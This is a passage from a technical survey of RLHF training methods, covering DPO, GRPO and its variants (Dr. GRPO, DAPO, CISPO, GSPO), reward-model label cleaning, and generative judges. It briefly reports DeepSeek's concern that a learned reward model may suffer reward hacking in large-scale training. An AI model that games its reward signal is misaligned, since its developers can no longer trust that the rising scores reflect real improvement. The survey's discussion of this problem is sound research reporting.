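$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

RRHF trains a model to make the better answer more probable than the worse one. DPO trains it so that the better answer gains more probability than the worse one from the start of training, which can happen even if the better answer remains less probable. DPO's loss follows from the KL-penalised reward that PPO maximises, while the RRHF and PRO papers give no such derivation for their losses.

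Without a reference model, those two methods depend on other restraints. When Song and colleagues removed both the fine-tuning loss and the scaling by reward differences, PRO's score on the Alpaca lists fell from 58.72 to 32.33, and its answers lost nearly all resemblance to the reference text. Removing either one alone did far less damage. The fine-tuning loss seems to partly replace PPO's KL penalty.

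*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues at Google, February 2024) compared several ranking losses on the same small model, with eight sampled answers per prompt. PRO's listwise loss and DPO's pairwise loss, applied to every pair in the list, produced results too close for the difference to matter. On Reddit summaries, a reward model scored the output of the model trained with PRO's loss above the target summary 88.3% of the time, against 88.5% for DPO's. On Anthropic's dialogues, the figures were 90.6% and 91.1%.

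The Google researchers criticized the listwise loss for using only the order of the answers, so that answers rated 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 train the model the same way as answers rated 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their own loss gives more weight to pairs that differ more in rating and rank, and it scored 90.6% and 92.6%. This criticism does not apply to the full version of PRO, which they did not test, because its scaling uses the size of the reward differences. It does agree with Song and colleagues' own finding that ranking the whole list added little. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) later reported that another listwise loss beat both pairwise and earlier listwise methods, but that method also relied on a reward model to rank the answers.

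## Keeping reinforcement learning but removing the value model

RRHF, RAFT and PRO replaced PPO entirely. Other researchers thought only the value model needed to be removed. They kept the loop in which the policy model writes new answers and learns from their scores, and looked for a less computationally demanding way to estimate what score to expect.

### Why a value model may be unnecessary

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2023) argued for removing the value model. The researchers worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, at Nanjing University and at two other institutions. Value models come from research on games and robots, where the same action can lead to different results, rewards arrive along the way, and finishing an attempt may be slow. Predicting the outcome saves a lot of trial and error in those settings.

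In text generation, by contrast, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and the reward arrives once, when the answer is complete. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters usually finishes an answer within three seconds, so the trainer can let it finish and use the score. Training a model takes more than four times as much memory as running it, so a value model as large as the policy model accounts for roughly half of PPO's memory.

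Without a value model, the obvious choice is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It takes the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the answer more likely, and multiplies it by the answer's reward. When Li and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward hardly improved and the gradients were very noisy. If every answer to a prompt scores between 8 and 10, for example, REINFORCE makes each sampled answer more likely, even the worst, and favors the good ones only through slightly larger updates. With enough samples, the good answers still gain probability over the bad ones, but a training batch has few samples.

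ReMax subtracts a baseline. For each prompt the model writes a second answer $\bar{y}$ by always choosing the most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding, and the gradient estimate becomes

$$\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

If the greedy answer scores 9, a sampled answer that scores 9.5 has a weight of 0.5 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 8.5 has a weight of −0.5 and becomes less likely. Subtracting the greedy answer's score does not bias the gradient estimate, because that score is the same whichever answer the model samples. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so subtracting the same number from every answer's score leaves the average update unchanged.

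The claim that the baseline reduces noise is less well supported. Li and colleagues proved it only for answers one token long, with two tokens to choose from, when the better token has a probability of at most one half. They conjectured that it holds generally. Even in this case, the baseline can increase the noise when the rewards have opposite signs. If the better token has a probability of 0.4 and earns 1, and the other earns −1, subtracting the greedy reward makes the variance 36 times larger. The experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model provides stronger evidence. In it, the baseline made the gradients much smaller and steadier, and the reward rose.

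Zhipu described a method based on the same idea a few months later, but it generated its reference answers before training. ReMax instead takes its greedy answer from the current model, so the baseline rises as the model improves.

### What ReMax saved, and when

The team trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with four A100 processors. PPO ran out of memory without offloading, a slow technique that moves part of its data off the processors. ReMax could run without offloading. One pass through 45,000 samples took 6.0 hours for PPO with offloading, 2.8 hours for ReMax with offloading, and 2.4 hours for ReMax without it. In the conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported a memory saving of about 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

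Both methods reached an average reward of 5.13, compared with 2.63 for DPO. On 805 separate questions, GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's 63.6% of the time. However, ReMax's answers to the dialogue prompts averaged 178 tokens and PPO's 132, so GPT-4 may have preferred ReMax partly for its longer answers. Li and colleagues blamed the growth in length on the reward model's training data rather than the algorithm.

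ReMax's speed advantage over PPO depends on how much of each step the model spends generating text. The ReMax paper estimates that a PPO step takes one round of generation and two of training, while a ReMax step takes two of generation and one of training. In the paper's runs, PPO spent about 5 seconds generating and 53 seconds training, so halving the training saved far more time than doubling the generation added. Zhipu's PPO runs spent more than 80% of their time on generation. At that ratio, the same estimate implies that a ReMax step would take about 70% longer than a PPO step, although the freed memory would allow larger batches.

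### GRPO and the average of a group

DeepSeek's GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, takes its baseline from the average score of many sampled answers to the prompt. They shared the concern about memory and argued that a value model has little to learn from, because normally only the last token receives a score and the model must predict the outcome at every earlier one. They also thought that comparing answers within a group suited reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

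Suppose the model writes $G$ answers to a prompt, and their rewards have a mean of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $s$. If answer $y_i$ has the reward $r_i$, the advantage of every token in it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

and GRPO maximises the group's average of

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big]$$

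GRPO takes the clipped term, including the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, from PPO. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. GRPO subtracts it from the objective instead of from the reward, which keeps the advantages simple to compute.

If four answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.61, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the last two less likely, while the second answer has no effect beyond the KL term. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change the advantages, so GRPO, like RAFT, is unaffected when some prompts score higher than others. But if the first answer contains a clumsy sentence, GRPO gives that sentence the same advantage as the rest. Shao and colleagues also tried a version that scores each step of a solution and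 credits each token with the scores of the steps that end after it.

Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on mathematics and trained it on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not part of the training. They did not report a PPO run on the same data, so these gains are evidence that GRPO works, but not that a group average beats a value model.

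In this run, the policy model took only one step on each batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Several of GRPO's faults appear only when a model takes many steps on the same answers, so they could not have appeared here.

### Learned rewards before R1, checked answers after it

The DeepSeekMath rewards came from a reward model trained on whether solutions were correct rather than on people's preferences. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its general-purpose models too, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

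GRPO became widely used only after *DeepSeek-R1* was published in January 2025, and with a different kind of reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model behind R1, using rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. It avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, according to a DeepSeek passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Most of the replications listed in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also combined GRPO with rule-based rewards.

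R1's training brought back learned preferences in its final stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes this stage as a second round of GRPO that added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based ones. According to the survey, this was feasible only because the earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning.

When researchers began to find faults in GRPO in 2025, they were mostly training models to solve mathematics problems, with rewards based only on whether the answer was correct. Their evidence applies to RLHF only where the fault lies in GRPO's formula and not in the type of reward.

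### Two divisions that distort the result

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO itself caused part of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and Chen's team worked outside the Chinese groups, at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore.

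GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length $|y_i|$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct. The researchers found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, although PPO's formula does not include it.

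Dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very hard and very easy questions. With 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half are right, but 0.24 if only one is right or only one is wrong. The division multiplies the advantages by 2 in the first case and by about 4 in the others. With a learned reward model, the division can also magnify noise. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, nearly as large as those in the earlier example, where the scores really differed.

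The fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter with no loss of accuracy. In the team's main result, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American school competition, after 27 hours of training on eight processors. The starting model accounts for a good deal of that score, since it already scored 16.7%.

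After both deletions, the method is the same as RLOO, up to a constant factor. RLOO is an earlier method from outside China, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) names it as Apple's main RLHF algorithm.

### Groups that teach nothing and answers that all look alike

Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 with that model, but the researchers' first GRPO run reached only 30%. *DAPO* (2025) describes how they closed the gap. The team also released its code and 17,000 training problems.

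Zhipu had discarded prompts whose answers all scored about the same, but only once, before PPO began. Problems also become easy during training. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves, so less of each batch is useful and the training signal becomes noisier. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with problems the model gets right only some of the time.

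The answers to a problem also became nearly identical early in training. The team traced this to the upper clipping limit. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to certainty, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, so unusual continuations have little chance to spread. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The difference compounds, so a token that reached its limit in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. DeepSeek had noticed something similar. The contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with a larger clipping range that improved GRPO.

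The team added its changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the group | 42 |
| + replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The largest gain came from replacing the useless groups, although the gains might have been divided differently if the changes had been added in another order. Giving tokens equal weight, which removes GRPO's division by each answer's length, added only one point but made training steadier. DAPO passed DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps, but each step needs more sampled answers because DAPO throws some away. The developers say that a few very long answers determine how long generation takes, so the extra answers need not add much time.

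In RLHF, a learned reward model rarely gives every response in a group exactly the same score, so this filter would seldom apply without a threshold for scores that are too close. The limit on rare tokens comes from the clipping rule, so it applies whatever the reward.

### Clipping that removes the wrong tokens

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, had a more severe clipping problem when it trained its model for 16 steps on each batch of answers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which can mark a turn in the reasoning, were rare in the base model's output. Their probabilities jumped past the limit at the first step, so they contributed nothing to the other 15. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, helped less in this setting.

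MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the token's weight without discarding the token. It maximises

$$\text{clip}(\rho_t)\, A_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

and treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. Suppose "Wait" rises from a probability of 0.01 to 0.015 in a good answer, a ratio of 1.5. Under GRPO with a limit of 1.2, its gradient is now zero. Under CISPO with the same limit, it keeps a gradient with a weight of 1.2. This makes the estimate slightly biased, which the developers accepted in return for learning from every token. On the Qwen model and training problems used for DAPO, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half the steps.

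MiniMax then used CISPO to train M1 on both problems that rules could check and 25,000 more general tasks that needed a reward model. For general tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing, the reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. M1 is therefore one of the few cases where a repaired version of GRPO was also used for something close to RLHF, but MiniMax tested CISPO against the alternatives only on mathematics.

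### From tokens to whole answers

A month later, Alibaba's Qwen team argued in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that the ratio itself was the problem. The answers in a batch come from a slightly older version of the model, and reweighting them by the ratio of new to old probabilities should correct for that. This correction works on average over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. In the team's view, its ratios therefore correct nothing and only add noise, which builds up over long answers. They had seen runs collapse and fail to recover even when restarted from an earlier saved model with different settings.

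Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1.5 times as likely and the others do not change, $s_i$ is only 1.0004. The clipping limits have to be correspondingly tight, and the team set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. When an answer crosses its limit, GSPO drops all of it. (The DeepSeek-V3 report had also written GRPO with a single ratio for each answer, but without the root that adjusts for length.)

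GSPO helped most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts that processed a given answer changed after every update, so token probabilities fluctuated. GRPO had worked only when the team recorded which experts each answer used and forced the model to reuse them, which took extra memory and communication. GSPO trained the same model stably without this step and reached higher scores than GRPO with the same amount of computation. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

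GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which seems to contradict MiniMax's finding that discarding tokens hinders learning. Both results could be true if the effect depends on which tokens are discarded. GRPO's rule selectively discards rare words whose probability is rising fast, while GSPO discards common and rare words together. Neither company tested its method against the other's.

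There is also some doubt about why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared training runs of the same mixture-of-experts model that used GSPO's clipping with and without its ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is to be expected, since the clipping limits keep the weight so close to 1 that it can hardly make a difference. The result supports the Qwen team's complaint about noisy token weights, but it suggests that GSPO improves training by leaving out answers whose probability has changed too much, rather than by reweighting the rest.

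DeepSeek kept GRPO but modified it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the estimate of the KL divergence to account for the tokens having come from an older version of the model. It also leaves out below-average answers when the current model's probabilities have moved too far from those of the model that generated them. DeepSeek found that this stabilized some otherwise unstable training runs.

Most work in 2026 has tried to recover the detail that GSPO gives up. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using a single ratio for a whole answer hides which tokens deserve credit and that tight clipping slows learning, so it combines token-level and answer-level ratios. *HISPO* (2026) divides each answer into segments based on the model's uncertainty at each point, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) modifies GSPO to control changes in answer length. The value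 model had been used to evaluate the parts of an answer separately, and some ByteDance researchers had meanwhile gone back to training one.

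## Correcting preference data and reward-model training

GRPO and its successors change how a policy model learns from its scores, but they can't correct wrong scores. In January 2024, six months after its work on PPO, the Fudan group published *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which identifies two weaknesses in reward modeling. Annotators' comparisons contain mistakes and near-ties, and a reward model trained on one kind of answer scores other kinds poorly.

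The Fudan group again used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and kept a tenth of its roughly 170,000 comparisons for validation. They had good reason to doubt the labels, since Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Every experiment used Llama 2 7B.

### Ten reward models vote on each label

The group trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then had each one score both answers in every pair. The average gap between the two scores is the pair's preference strength:

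$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w)-r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

A negative value means the models on average gave a higher score to the answer the annotator rejected. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative value, even though the models had trained on those labels.

In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. That pair has a strength of −5.86. A pair of clarifying questions about a running routine, nearly equal in quality, has a strength of 0.0027. A pair in which one reply refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies one has a strength of 9.16.

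To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of the group near zero and 16.4% of the weakest. But the weakest group, where GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels, is only about 3% of the validation set. Many other pairs with negative values lie close to zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance.

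The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths predicted the validation labels worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Models trained on the other six tenths all learned something useful, but the one trained on the strongest tenth did not perform best. Its training loss fell almost to zero as it picked up surface patterns.

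The poor results for the weakest tenths are weaker evidence of mislabeling than they appear. The ten models picked out those pairs for contradicting the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on those pairs will learn the reverse of that pattern whether or not the labels are wrong.

### Flipping labels, softening them and adding a margin

The simplest repair is to flip the labels of the weakest pairs. When the group did this for the bottom 20%, reward models trained on those pairs predicted the validation labels much better.

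A gentler repair is to soften the label, so that the reward model no longer treats the annotator's choice as certain:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log P-\alpha\log(1-P)$$

$P$ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, this loss is lowest when $P$ is 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2, so training stops widening the gap there. With $\alpha$ at 1, using the loss is the same as flipping the label. Softening the labels helped with wrong labels and with the strongest pairs, where it kept the model from fitting surface patterns so quickly. It made almost no difference to near-ties.

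The group also added a margin, which demands a bigger score gap for pairs with a clearer winner. Meta had done this for Llama 2, using annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred answer was. Fudan used the estimated strength $\hat\mu$ instead, which needs no extra annotation. However, the paper prints the loss as

$$-\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-\hat\mu\big]$$

This version would do nothing. The strength is a fixed number by this point, so adding it changes the reported loss but not the gradient, and the reward model would train exactly as before. The margin has to go inside the sigmoid:

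$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\hat\mu\big)$$

If the current score gap is 1, the gradient that widens it has a magnitude of 0.27 without a margin, 0.73 with a strength of 2, and 0.05 with a strength of −2. The margin therefore makes the model learn more from clear pairs and less from suspect ones, though it never reverses a label. The group reports that the margin improved accuracy, so its code presumably used this form.

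In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade how much better each preferred answer was than the rejected one, then used the grades as margins when training the reward model. Accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs rose slightly, from 60.8% to 61.7%.

Fudan's follow-up paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), repeats the misprint but also offers a method that avoids the problem. The method turns the strength directly into a soft label, $\sigma(\hat\mu)$. A strength of 2 becomes a target probability of 88%, 0 becomes 50%, and −2 becomes 12%, which reverses the original label. This one formula takes the place of flipping labels, softening them and adding a margin.

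It also removes the annotator's choice from the final loss. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, $\hat\mu$ would change sign but the target would stay the same. The new reward model learns to match the average prediction of the ten old ones, so annotators' choices affect it only through the training of those ten models.

### What the cleaning achieved

The group compared its reward models on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. The standard model and the one with only a margin scored highest on the original labels, where their accuracy peaked at about 4,500 steps and then declined. On the other two sets their accuracy fluctuated, while the models trained on flipped or softened labels stayed steady and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard model was fitting the annotators' mistakes, which is right if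 GPT-4's labels are more accurate than the original ones.

They then ran PPO with no KL penalty. With the standard and margin-only reward models, KL divergence rose sharply late in training and perplexity fluctuated. With the cleaned reward models, KL divergence rose linearly and perplexity stayed fairly steady. This qualifies the group's earlier finding that PPO needs a KL penalty to stay stable, because some of the instability evidently came from bad labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy models much better on harmful prompts, but the gain on ordinary requests was smaller.

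The ten reward models were trained on the same labels they are used to check. They also share a starting model and differ only in the order of training. Their vote can identify a label that conflicts with most of the others, but not a mistake that most annotators make, such as favouring long answers. Voting may also mark real disagreement as error, particularly in a dataset that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness.

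GPT-4 is an outside check, so its agreement with the vote is good evidence that many of the weakest labels were wrong. But GPT-4 models also judged the final answers, so any preference they share with the reward models would look like success at both stages.

Flipping is the riskiest repair when the vote is wrong, because flipping a correct pair teaches the model the opposite of what people prefer, while removing it only loses one example. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares removal and flipping by training Llama 3 8B with DPO. Removal generally worked better, and flipping sometimes made the model worse because some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping also didn't help when both answers contained harmful suggestions.

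### Adapting the reward model as answers change

Better labels do not solve Fudan's other problem, that a reward model may judge unfamiliar answers badly. The group tried two remedies.

The first was contrastive learning, which the group used to separate the representations of preferred and rejected answers, since these overlapped heavily in an ordinary reward model. They used SimCSE, a technique for learning sentence representations, which passes the same answer through the model twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off. An extra loss then pulls the two representations together and pushes them away from those of other answers. The PPO runs became steadier, and the policy models were slightly better.

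The other remedy, MetaRM, deals with the changes that PPO itself causes. As the policy model changes, the reward model starts giving nearly equal scores to different answers to the same prompt. MetaRM retrains it using new answers from the policy model, but without asking anyone to label them. Each step has two parts:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

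Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $J$ grows with the score gaps between new answers to the same prompt, and $L$ is the usual loss on the original human-labelled preference pairs. The algorithm takes a trial step that widens these gaps. It then computes the correction that would reduce $L$ after that step, and applies it to the original weights. Repeating this favours a reward model that can distinguish between new answers and still fit the original labels.

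The weakness of $J$ is that it measures only the size of the gap between two answers' scores. Scoring a bad new answer far above a good one raises $J$ just as much as the reverse, so the reward model has to learn which answer is better from the old labels alone.

Wang and colleagues alternated MetaRM with PPO for several rounds, this time with a KL penalty. People then compared each round's answers with those of the SFT model on 100 prompts for each dialogue task, and on Reddit summaries. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

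| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | | | 69–19 |

Results improved for three rounds on dialogue and four on summaries. The later declines are small enough to be due to chance, but in the fourth dialogue round the reward kept rising while perplexity changed erratically, and the researchers suspected the reward was no longer reliable. Anthropic and the InternLM2 team had collected new human comparisons between rounds, so improving for several rounds without new labels saves labeling work.

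The best MetaRM models also beat ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. This comparison favors MetaRM, because ordinary PPO seems to have had only one round and the researchers picked MetaRM's best round after seeing the results. Some of the advantage may come from more training. The method also appeared in a separate paper, *MetaRM* (2024).

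### Skywork-Reward-V2: people check the labels

The Fudan group acknowledged that it had tested only one model size and collected no new preference data. In 2025, three Chinese teams used far more data, and each got its labels in a different way.

Skywork AI, part of the company Kunlun, concentrated most on cleaning the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They began with eight rounds on about a million pairs. Annotators checked some of the labels, using search engines to verify facts and running code to test it. Language models labelled many more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human-checked ones, and then chose new pairs that resembled those it got wrong.

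The remaining pairs went through automatic filters. These accepted labels that matched the predictions of the best reward model from the earlier rounds, and language models judged the rest. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided an additional check. This resembles Fudan's vote, except that the models used for judging were trained mostly on checked labels rather than the suspect ones.

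The team's experiments support the extra effort. In an early version, training on another 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the initial reward model, while filtered pairs kept raising its score. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points to the average benchmark score. The quality of the human checking mattered a great deal:

| What the annotators had | Gain over a score of 71.0 |
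|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI tools and the full procedure | +3.2 |

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 88.6. This seems to contradict *Clean First, Align Later*, but flipping helps when most of the flagged labels are wrong, and Skywork's checks were probably more accurate.

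Liu and colleagues also found that, in one family of 27-billion-parameter reward models, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. This limited evidence favours Fudan's work on labels over its work on margins.

### WorldPM: votes from a public forum

Several of the Fudan researchers had meanwhile worked with Alibaba's Qwen team on a project that relied on a large amount of data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange websites and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs. Anthropic researchers had used forum votes this way in 2021 but had not studied how the results changed with scale.

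With more data, all the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, and the smallest did not improve at all. On tests of subjective preference, none of the models improved.

Wang, Lin and colleagues traced part of this last result to style. Early in training, a model picked the higher-voted answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Its accuracy then rose slowly on pairs where the shorter answer had more votes and held steady on pairs where the longer one did. As the model relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who still favoured long answers.

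This finding suggests a weakness in Fudan's voting method. Reward models trained on relatively little data may rely on length and vote against labels that favour a shorter answer. The method would then mistake those labels for noise, even though they teach a larger model not to rely on length.

WorldPM is meant as a starting point for training on human comparisons, and it helped most when few were available. With about 7,000 comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on code from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.5%. Results on safety were mixed. The researchers concluded that better judgement on subjective questions will depend less on adding such data than on improving annotation and preference modelling.

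### POLAR: learning to tell models apart

POLAR, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan, starts without any preference labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, had one language model write two continuations of a text, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model write a third, $b$. The reward model reads two continuations at a time and minimises

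$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

so it learns to give a higher score when the same model wrote both. No one has to decide which text is better, which let the team generate 3.6 trillion tokens of training data with 184 models and saved training versions.

Learning to recognise who wrote a text doesn't teach a reward model to judge it, so the model is then trained on human rankings. Annotators rank three answers to each prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. During PPO, every prompt therefore needs a reference answer, and the policy model gets a higher reward for answers that the reward model scores as closer to it.

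On science and technical questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the answer people preferred 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The same version also beat a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model by an average of 5.8 points. The older models were at a disadvantage because they had never been trained to use a reference answer, though the researchers tested them with and without one and reported the better result.

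Without its pre-training, POLAR remained competitive at predicting preferences, but a policy model trained with it averaged 60.8 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 63.2 when POLAR was pre-trained. A conventional reward model, trained on the same human rankings but without reference answers, produced a policy model that averaged 59.7. Most of POLAR's advantage in this comparison therefore came from pre-training, which taught it to tell models apart, and about a third came from having a reference answer.

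The method shifts annotation work as much as it removes it, because a person or a stronger model has to write a good reference answer for every training prompt. A good answer may also score too low if it takes a different approach from the reference. Dou and colleagues suggest using several references for open-ended prompts. In preliminary tests, they also found that an answer to a different prompt with similar reasoning could sometimes serve as the reference.

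## Using written critiques as the reward signal

POLAR compares an answer with a reference, but it still returns only a number. If one answer scores 2.1 and another 1.4, the scores don't show whether the difference comes from accuracy, length or tone. When Fudan's reward model scored an invented biography of a gymnast higher than a correct answer, the scores didn't show why.

Several Chinese groups concluded that the judge should write a critique first and take the score from it, an approach called a generative reward model. They expected that people could read the critique and spot its mistakes. They also hoped that a judge that writes critiques could apply different standards to a poem, an email and a proof, whereas a single learned score often does well on some kinds of comparison and badly on others. The earliest of these judges were meant to replace GPT-4 in comparing chatbots, and their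 developers discussed using them as rewards only briefly.

### Auto-J and what its critiques added

In October 2023, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners released Auto-J, a judge model with 13 billion parameters (Li, Sun et al., 2023, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*). They sorted requests into 58 types, such as planning or summarising, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. GPT-4 then used the criteria to compare pairs of answers from public preference datasets. The team kept only the pairs where GPT-4's verdict matched the human label, which left 3,436.

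Another 960 judgments each rate a single answer. For these, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged them. Critiques that followed the criteria could miss details the criteria did not cover. Auto-J, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, was trained to produce all these judgments without seeing the criteria. In early trials that included the criteria in its input, it often just paraphrased them.

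The main test used 1,392 pairs of answers with human labels, including ties. Auto-J judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and a verdict counted as a match only if it was the same both times and agreed with the human label. Auto-J matched the human label on 55.0% of pairs, compared with 42.7% for ChatGPT and 62.3% for GPT-4.

Writing critiques did not make these verdicts more accurate. A version trained to output only the verdict also scored 55.0%, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs scored 54.5%. Auto-J's advantage was that its critiques explained its verdicts without reducing accuracy.

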